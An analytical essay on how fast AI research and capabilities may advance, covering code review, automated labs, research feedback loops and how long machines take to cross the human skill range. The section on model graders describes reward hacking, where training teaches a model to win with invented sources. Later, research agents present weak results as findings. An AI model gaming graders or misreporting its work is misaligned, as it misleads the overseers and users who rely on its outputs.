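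In public AI projects, human review is less common for code that appears to be AI-written. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 such projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The difference vanished after weighting by contributor, so the habits of a few prolific people may explain it. Among "fleet operators", broadly people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%.

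AI tools increase coding activity more than they increase releases of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of these tools, using data on more than 100,000 developers. Coding activity, measured by how often developers saved a set of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents they direct step by step, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases rose by only 30%. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but people didn't use apps any more than before.

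Demirer and colleagues blame the steps that people still do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can replace the other, and it is zero when neither can replace the other at all. As a rough illustration, suppose coding is the AI's part of the work and people's part stays fixed. A standard formula from economics then gives

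releases = (a × coding^(−3) + 1 − a)^(−1/3)

where both quantities equal 1 before AI and an elasticity of 0.25 produces the powers. To match the measured rises, a has to be about 0.57. Even unlimited coding would then increase releases by only about a third. As with Amdahl's law, people would have to speed up the other steps to get more.

Neither study measures how fast models learn. A developer can train a model on millions of tests even while customers wait for reviewers. But feedback on what the tests leave out, such as whether a design is sound or a product is useful, comes from reviewers' decisions and customers' reactions, so training on it can go no faster than people produce it.

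### Letting models do the marking

One remedy for slow checking is to have another model mark the attempts. The grader doesn't need to be as skilled as the model it marks, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It can also run code, consult a reference answer or work through a list of criteria that experts wrote. Its throughput grows with the hardware, as does that of the model it marks.

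Training may exploit a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers and rejects nearly all wrong ones, but passes 95% of wrong answers that cite a convincing but invented source. If such answers are rare at first, the grader looks accurate. But training strengthens whatever scores best on average, so with enough practice the model will come to prefer invented sources to correct answers. The grader's worst weakness therefore matters more than its average accuracy, if the model finds it. The program that beat KataGo won in the same way, by practising against a fixed opponent until it found a flaw.

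In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used one model as a stand-in for human judges, trained other models as graders to imitate its scores, and then trained a language model to score highly with the graders. The graders' scores kept rising, but the original judge's scores rose for a while and then fell. With larger graders trained on more examples, the fall came later. Graders are far more capable now, but the models that practise against them have also become far more capable.

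Relying on automated reviewers did no visible harm to the company that He and colleagues studied. This is mildly encouraging, but the company's coding tools were commercial products that had presumably never been trained against those particular reviewers. A grader that has worked well for years can fail once a model is trained to get high scores from it.

Developers can reduce the risk by using several different graders, retraining them as faults are found, and having people mark a sample. Marking one in a thousand of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts would take one person about half a year, instead of 440 years for all of them. People would still set the standard without having to mark every attempt. But a small sample can miss a rare trick until the model has learned to use it often, and sampling works only while people can recognise a right answer. If even the best experts can't judge a model's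 work, and no proof checker or test applies, developers may have to wait for the results.

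## Laboratory science and AI research, where each trial is an experiment

In laboratory science, researchers can run more experiments at once but often can't shorten them, because a faster chip doesn't make cells grow or patients recover any sooner. AI research falls between laboratory science and games like chess, which a program can play in three seconds. AI experiments run on computers, but the large ones take weeks or months and have to share the same scarce chips.

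### Ten rounds of a two-week experiment

Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses of a drug that stops certain cells from growing. Each experiment takes two weeks and shows whether one dose is high enough. If she always tests the middle of the remaining doses, each result rules out half of them, so she needs ten experiments. If she takes a week between experiments to analyse the result and plan the next one, the project takes 29 weeks.

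An AI system that does the analysis and planning in an hour cuts this to 20 weeks and nine hours. Making the system think a thousand times faster would save at most another nine hours.

Parallel experiments save more. If she tests three evenly spaced doses at once, each round leaves a quarter of the doses instead of half. In general, m experiments per round divide the range into m + 1 parts, so

rounds = log(1,024) / log(m + 1)

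| Experiments per round | Rounds | Weeks of experiments | Experiments in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 4 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 2 | 1,023 |

This is much like the batch size trade-off in training. Each further saving in time requires many more trials, and the project takes at least two weeks no matter how many are run.

Good judgement also reduces the number of rounds. If the system can tell from earlier research that only 32 of the doses are plausible, five rounds are enough even with one experiment at a time. So an AI system could speed up this project a lot by knowing more, but only a little by thinking faster.

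A biologist can run experiments in parallel only if she can list them all in advance. A chemist who has to make a compound before she can modify it can't do both steps at once. In medicine, a study of whether patients are alive after five years takes at least five years, however many patients take part. *When AI builds itself*, which describes how AI is speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point about learning what a drug does over decades of use.

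A program can sometimes predict an experiment's result, which makes the experiment unnecessary. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can often predict a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while finding it in a laboratory can take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over about half a century, and few other fields have a collection like that.

### An automated laboratory

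Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply with a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-open cells and many other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much each mixture produced.

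A round went like this:

1. GPT-5 designed recipes for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate had room for 78 recipes, with four copies of each, as well as samples for comparison.
2. A program rejected any design that the laboratory couldn't carry out.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured the glow.
4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what they might mean and designed the next round.

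The laboratory completed six rounds and 480 plates in six months. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different recipes, but their counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI announced more than 36,000. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

That is about 160 recipes a day. AlphaZero played as many games of chess in about an eighth of a second.

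Most of the six months must have gone on getting plates through the equipment and on the work that people did between rounds, because six 20-hour incubations, one per round, add up to only five days. The laboratory got through fewer than three plates a day on average, so only about two were incubating at a time. It tested a huge number of recipes but averaged only one round a month, although OpenAI says in its announcement that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove it.

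People also contributed to the improvement. They diluted some ingredients so that the robots could measure them accurately, and bought others that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round, they changed the DNA and improved how they prepared the cell contents. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 access to the internet, data-analysis software and the paper that described the best published recipe. Costs fell sharply in that round, but the results don't show how much of the fall was due to GPT-5.

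The small wells also didn't fully reproduce conditions in the larger tubes, where the researchers measured the final cost, probably because the mixtures got different amounts of oxygen. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the wells. Another recipe produced more in the wells (0.78) but less in the tubes (2.77). A fast, cheap experiment can therefore have its own reality gap, and the researchers had to repeat the promising recipes in tubes by hand.

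### AI research with a score

In AI research, a trial often consists of changing how a model trains and then testing whether it improved. With a small model this can take minutes, so an AI system can run many trials in a day.

Anthropic gives each new version of its model Claude the same task. Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing checks that the results are correct. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

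These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company warns that the 52-fold gain doesn't mean it can train real models 52 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the chip better. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

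Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to work on a safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They chose their own experiments and shared their findings, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so a method that works in small experiments can fail in large ones.

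### Research without a score

A company's research also includes deciding which questions to ask and which results to believe. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision, and in August it completed 26%. These figures come from Anthropic's own index, and its models made the ratings.

The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If AI did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In practice, AI also helps people with their share of the work. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company believes the true figure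 was somewhat lower. It also says human code review has become a bottleneck and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similarly heavy use at the company, where agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

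By its own measurements, OpenAI now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how close agents are to doing that. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

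The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers clearly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed research directions much like the researchers' own, but tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers criticised their drafts dozens of times, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

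Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They could have run more trials, so higher throughput probably wouldn't have helped. They lacked the judgement to see that their work wasn't good enough and start again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got much the same result. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's writing. Developers have also since released stronger models.

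Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed different models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

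Judgement of this kind is hard to train because there is no easy way to verify that research is good. Even expert reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such decisions would get very noisy scores, each of which would take experts hours to produce.

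### Whether computing power limits research

Even a system with excellent judgement would need computing power to test its ideas. OpenAI already seems to be short of chips. In August, new security rules restricted work on its model Astra, and over the following week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

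The argument that computing power will hold back AI research is easiest to see with a simple formula:

output = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

Here L is research labour, whether people or AI systems do it, and K is the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If labour rises to 10 and computing power stays the same, output rises to about 1.8. With 100 times the labour, output is 1.98. Even unlimited labour only doubles the original output, because millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

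This is Amdahl's law again, with half the work speeding up and half staying the same. The limit of 2 comes from giving labour and computing power equal weight. If computing power had a weight of a quarter, the limit would be 4.

The formula may also be wrong to assume that labour is a poor substitute for computing power. A better researcher can design experiments more carefully, drop bad ideas before testing them and learn from smaller models. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives the same result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments.

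Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the quantity Demirer and colleagues estimated for programmers and AI tools. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. With computing power fixed, output has a ceiling however much labour is added only if the elasticity is below 1. The table shows output for different elasticities when computing power stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
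|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If they were replacing labour with computing power as computing got cheaper, the elasticity is about 2.58.

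But models also became much larger. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. Assuming experiments have to be this large, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

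So the same data support both the first and the last row of the table. Which row is right depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models, and that can't be determined from these data. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If the true ratio changed a lot over time, both estimates could be wrong.

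Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that as the largest models grow, small experiments may reveal less and less about what works. More research might produce better ways to extrapolate.

A ceiling wouldn't stop progress, because the supply of chips is growing. With unlimited labour, output in the formula is 2K, so it grows as fast as computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. AI research could therefore keep speeding up, but only as quickly as people can build chips, power plants and data centres.

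### Whether faster research sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Progress accelerates by itself only if each round of improvement pays for a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this feedback loop by multiplying three quantities:

strength = return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

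If the strength is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips. If it is below 1, the extra progress fades unless people or chips increase.

One analysis measures AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By its figures, each year the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to a third, while research effort has roughly tripled. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore taken about one doubling of effort. Doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. More capable AI can in turn speed up AI research, and for this loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research productivity, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

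The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear AI helped programmers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point and the strength of the loop is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength is probably lower.

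Even a loop that can't sustain itself can speed up progress substantially. In this model, if people and chips keep increasing at a steady rate, the long-run pace of progress in algorithms is 1 / (1 − strength) times what it would be without the loop. At a strength of 0.56, progress is about 2.3 times as fast. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the strength is 0.28 and progress is about 1.4 times as fast.

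The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls each year to a tenth of its previous level, rather than a third. If so, the same research effort would have produced about twice as much progress, and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below the estimated gain of 9%.

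The loop may also be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that the rate of improvement in efficiency is the main uncertainty. In his model, research consists of different tasks. AI has to become able to do more of them and to do them with less computing, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. Neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI can't do some essential task, a million copies of it can't either.

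Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the runs. This happened in none of the fifth of runs where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so 49% is too high if that turns out to be a serious bottleneck.

Chan and colleagues describe what could happen once AI does all AI research. Doubling efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers that the same chips could run. Estimates for three areas of AI suggest that each doubling of research effort has produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. If that continued and nothing else slowed it down, research would be going ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it down,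 as could training runs that last three months.

The loop could also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, each ending when the things AI can't yet improve become the main cost.

### What faster research would shorten

Faster AI research matters more than faster progress in any single skill because it could reduce field time for every skill. Go programs spent decades below professional level, mostly because nobody had found the right method. Unlike a superhuman Go program, a system that is good at AI research could shorten that kind of wait in robotics or medicine by finding methods that need fewer trials, building better simulators or working out how to score tasks that only experts can judge today.

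The time saved would still depend on how much of the wait is spent on research. Better algorithms wouldn't shorten the time engineers need to build and test a new kind of robot, for example.

Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that an acceleration would reach every field at once. AI agents make the fastest progress where a computer can check the result, so they may first improve abilities that benefit from these checks, such as programming and mathematics. In most of these areas, trials are already quick and cheap. Abilities that depend on slow feedback from the world could lag far behind.

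Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying to improve its benchmark scores might find a much more sample-efficient way to learn. This would particularly help areas where trials are slow. In chess it would save a few hours of computing, but in a laboratory that can run only one round of experiments a month, a system that needed five rounds instead of fifty would save almost four years.

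## How long machines have taken to cross the human range, and what forecasters infer

The field has taken decades to move machines from beginner to superhuman in most games, but only a few years on some tests. AI Impacts looked for two dates for each of several skills: the year a machine first matched a human beginner and the year one matched or passed the best people.

| Skill | Level of a beginner | Level of the best people | Years between |
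|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996, already near expert level | 2016 | 20 |
| Sorting photographs into categories | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Several of these spans would change a lot with a different but equally reasonable choice of start or finish.

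### Where each crossing starts and ends

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program played at a rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's level. It dates the end to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and passed Garry Kasparov's 2,851. The starting date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1,000 in around 1950. The end could also be 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though one close match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Depending on these choices, the crossing took between 40 and 56 years.

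Starting higher on the scale makes a bigger difference. Between 1957 and 2006, the best program gained an average of about 43 rating points a year. At that pace, a program needs only about 15 years to climb from 2,200, the level of a chess master, to the top. Belle reached master level in 1983, 14 years before Deep Blue's victory.

The pace hardly changed once programs had passed the best people. They gained another 656 points by 2020, or about 47 a year, although programs now earn their ratings mostly against each other, so their ratings may not be exactly comparable with human ratings. Steadily growing computing power would produce a constant yearly gain like this, without speeding up or slowing down at the human level.

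The starting date for Go is only the latest possible one. Early programs didn't play in tournaments and had no ratings, so Grace relied on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go website.

The draughts dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) are also uncertain. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television in 1956, but it is unclear how well it played. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. Tinsley was much better than any other player at the time, so Chinook may have overtaken the second-best player years earlier.

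Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the start of the crossing to 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs told him that a simple one could already beat a new player then. He dates the end to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz by five games to none. Komincz had come about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AlphaStar was at a high professional level but not clearly at the top. The 1998 date is for the original StarCraft, whereas AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. Counting from 2010 would shorten the crossing to eight years.

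Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any person, and Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) mostly supports this view. DeepMind later limited the program's speed more strictly, and the new version outranked 99.8% of the players on StarCraft II's public ladder, which is still short of beating the best players.

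The medical case covers only the top of the human range. Diabetic retinopathy damages the back of the eye, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. According to Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the average specialist detects 82% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy eyes. An algorithm from 1996 detected 88.4% of cases but cleared only 83.5% of healthy eyes. Google's 2016 algorithm detected 97.5% of cases and cleared 93.4% of healthy eyes, about as good as the eight specialists in the same study. Johnson describes this as around ten years of progress, although the two algorithms are 20 years apart.

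Google's result didn't establish how well other systems would perform. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

Image classification has the shortest crossing and the least well-defined beginner level. AI Impacts had five people try the ImageNet test, which allows five guesses per picture. They were right 74% to 89% of the time, with a median of 81%. The neural network AlexNet passed the median in 2012. The crossing started in about 2011 if the worst of the five scores is the beginner level and in about 2014 if the best is, so it could have lasted anywhere from one to four years.

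AlexNet was also far ahead of its rivals. Every other entry in the 2012 contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, so the starting date depends on a single network.

AI Impacts set the top of the human range at the performance of the better of two trained volunteers, who got 5.1% of pictures wrong. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead defines beginner level as twice the human error rate and superhuman level as half of it, which gives a crossing time of four years, from 2013 to 2017. It also gives 18 years for one form of poker, but that count starts with a program that was already better than the average player.

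Many of the errors people make on ImageNet come from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, reports a later study that separated pictures requiring such distinctions from the rest and accepted more than one correct label. On the easier distinctions, the median person was right 99% of the time and the best model 95%. By that standard, machines had not finished crossing the human range in 2015.

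The three years also leave out the 14 or more that machines spent below the human range. The first complete chess program, by contrast, apparently already played like a beginner. Because people are naturally good at recognising objects but bad at chess, an untrained person is already hard to match in vision, and the gap between that person and an expert is smaller than in chess.

### Faster progress on recent tests

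ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The average person scores 60%. Leading AI systems scored about 3% in May 2025, and the best scored 84.6% in February 2026.

So machines took at most nine months to go from almost no success to well above the average person. They didn't cross the full human range, because the best people score far above 60%. At least two people had solved every puzzle the foundation used.

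ARC-AGI-2 is also much narrower than a profession. Each puzzle contains all the information the solver needs and has one right answer, so a developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and mark the attempts automatically. A lawyer has to find out what the client wants, notice what the client has left out and give advice that may turn out to be wrong years later.

A machine can lose its lead even when only the kind of puzzle changes. A month later, the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, although that setback lasted only about six months.

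Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. They also expect errors in rare cases to keep causing it to fail at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, unless a much stronger general AI arrives first. Some of them disagree sharply about how fast AI will advance, so their shared prediction is more interesting than one from either camp alone.

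### The argument for a quick crossing

Yudkowsky has long argued that machines will pass through the human range quickly because it is narrow. He thinks that on a scale of intelligence, the mouse is far below the chimpanzee, while the average person and Einstein are almost at the same point, whereas people tend to imagine the four at roughly equal distances. The average person and Einstein have the same kind of brain, and very little evolution separates them. The writer Scott Alexander illustrated the argument with a hypothetical machine that takes ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, then reaches the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

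Yudkowsky drew another argument for sudden progress from AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had simplified AlphaGo and removed everything it had learned from human games, and the program became stronger. He concluded that centuries of accumulated Go knowledge had not kept humans ahead of a machine with a good general method. He also pointed out that the program had improved this quickly without redesigning itself, whereas his earlier argument had relied mainly on AI that improves AI.

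He anticipated the objection that the real world, unlike Go, contains many facts that took people centuries to discover. He doubted this would slow machines much, since people learn such facts from each other fairly quickly and a machine could presumably do the same. That is a good answer for facts somebody already knows, but a machine may have to wait as long as anyone else for the result of an experiment nobody has run.

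In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) had already used historical evidence to answer the claim that the human range is narrow. Chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players, and backgammon programs about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill. The clearest exceptions were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic. Grace argued that if many separate skills each improve gradually, their average shouldn't jump suddenly, so a general AI would probably need some time to get from the simplest paid work to AI research.

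Grace cautioned that board games resemble each other, so they might all be exceptions. She added that general AI might gain more from extra hardware than chess programs, which gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power. From the weak link between brain size and intelligence in people, she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a brain would add 300 Elo points.

The human range in chess covers about 2,100 Elo, so a machine that gains 45 Elo per doubling of computing power needs about 47 doublings to cross it, while one that gains 300 needs seven. If computing power doubled every year and nothing else improved, the crossing would take about 47 years in the first case and seven in the second. Grace herself calls the correlations behind the 300 figure problematic.

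Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that beats people at a narrow job. Computer scientists have had such tools for decades, such as methods for sorting lists. He expected a system that could do most of the work in an economy to need a complicated combination of many tools. He thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, averaged over all fields. In *How different AGI software*, which he wrote for Overcoming Bias after an earlier version of AlphaGo, he argued that a single innovation sometimes brings a large gain, but that most progress is the sum of many small ones.

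### Where training-run time and field time fit in

Much of the disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky disappears once we separate the time a research field takes to cross the human range from the time a single training run takes. Grace's figure of four decades for chess is the time the field took. AlphaZero crossed the same range in under four hours of training.

Her evidence is therefore the better guide when a task still needs a new method, while his is better when a known method only needs more practice and the trials are quick.

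AlphaGo's invention surprised experts, but its next improvement was much easier to predict. DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January 2016, along with its win over Fan Hui. From early February, forecasters on the websites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol, which it did in March.

Hanson's claim concerns field time across the whole economy, so a three-day training run in one game is weak evidence against it. Large language models are stronger evidence because they use one general approach to write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions. However, they still depend on a great deal of other software to do useful work.

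Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own position in their debate had been. But he also came closer to Grace's view, concluding that if developers can make AI more capable just by adding computing power, without AI redesigning itself, it could spend some time above human level in interesting ways without becoming superintelligent.

### Why the human range might be wide

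In 2018 Alexander tried to explain why Yudkowsky's argument seemed so plausible when Grace's evidence pointed the other way. Grace had suggested that harmful mutations might explain the variation in human ability. Brains of the same design can perform very differently if some have more small faults, just as identical cars drive differently after years of wear. Alexander accepted that this could explain why people vary, but not why they vary so much compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

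Alexander also considered whether brains are unsuited to chess. A powerful computer that could only run the building game Minecraft would make a terrible calculator, because its owner would have to build the calculator out of virtual blocks. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and a few may be much better at it than others. This fits the contrast between chess and image recognition. But he offered driving as a counterexample, because it uses abilities that brains evolved for, yet machines had spent years between the worst drivers and the best.

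Another of Alexander's explanations was that a machine at "human level" is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. A driving system might react faster than any person but drive badly on ice. He found it odd that the average of these abilities would fall within the human range so often.

A slow crossing of the human range is less odd if success requires every part of a task. Suppose a task has ten parts, and machines take one year to go from beginner to superhuman at each, but at different times over 20 years. Their overall results could stay within the human range for most of those 20 years. Faster training would shorten the one-year crossings but not the waits for methods that work on the remaining parts.

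Alexander thought the evidence might best fit the view that people are far above other animals and that differences between people are correspondingly large. Machines improving at a steady pace would then take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution produced people from ape-like ancestors in only a few million years, so extra intelligence may be easy to add once the basic design works. He wasn't sure which would matter more.

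All four explanations are about how much skill separates a beginner from an expert. How many years a machine needs to gain that much skill also depends on its throughput and on whether it has a suitable method.

### OpenAI Five, trained twice

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system twice, which makes it unusually easy to distinguish development time from training time. The original took ten months. OpenAI then trained a second version, Rerun, from scratch with the final design, and it surpassed the original in two months with about 20% of the computation.

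Berner and colleagues point out that they couldn't have trained Rerun first, because its design included everything they had learned in the ten months before it. The two months may also be an overestimate, because the dates they give for the run, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are less than four weeks apart. Rerun was still improving when they stopped it.

Training-run time also affects field time, because researchers usually need more than one run to find a good design:

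field time ≈ time spent on everything else + number of full runs × length of each run

If Berner and colleagues had restarted training after each of their 20 or so major changes, at two months a run, the project would have taken 40 months, though they would probably have made fewer changes. Keeping the trained network through each change saved years, but it also meant that the original levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

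With ten times the throughput and no loss of efficiency, each run would take about six days, and 20 runs would take four months. Higher throughput can therefore speed up the search for a method if researchers work by training and testing complete systems, but it helps much less when nobody has an idea worth testing.

The ten months are short compared with the decades in Go mainly because OpenAI didn't have to invent its learning algorithm. OpenAI used PPO, which its researchers had published in 2017, and spent the time adapting it to Dota and running it on a huge scale. To predict from Go's 30 years or Rerun's two months how long the next skill will take, a forecaster needs to know how much of the method already exists.

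### Tasks with little room above people

Crossing the human range quickly matters less if there is little to gain beyond it. In draughts, for example, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Tinsley hardly ever lost, so even a perfect program couldn't have beaten him by much. Chess programs, by contrast, are now hundreds of rating points above the best human player.

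Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that few real tasks are like chess. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, without becoming a superintelligence beyond human control. They think people already perform many tasks close to the limit that chance and missing information allow. For example, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the human forecasters work in teams with simple software.

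Narayanan told EFF, a digital rights group, in an interview that doctors are limited by what medical research has discovered, so thinking faster wouldn't make them much better. He said writers may also be close to the limit of how persuasive text can be, since he doubts that any text could convince people of something they never wanted to believe.

In a set of World Bank slides, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so it can improve only as fast as people adopt it.

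*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that events have already contradicted the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. Results from 2026 make it possible to check this claim.

### Persuasion at human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The humans included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. Even when experts chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses, the AI was reliably more persuasive. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

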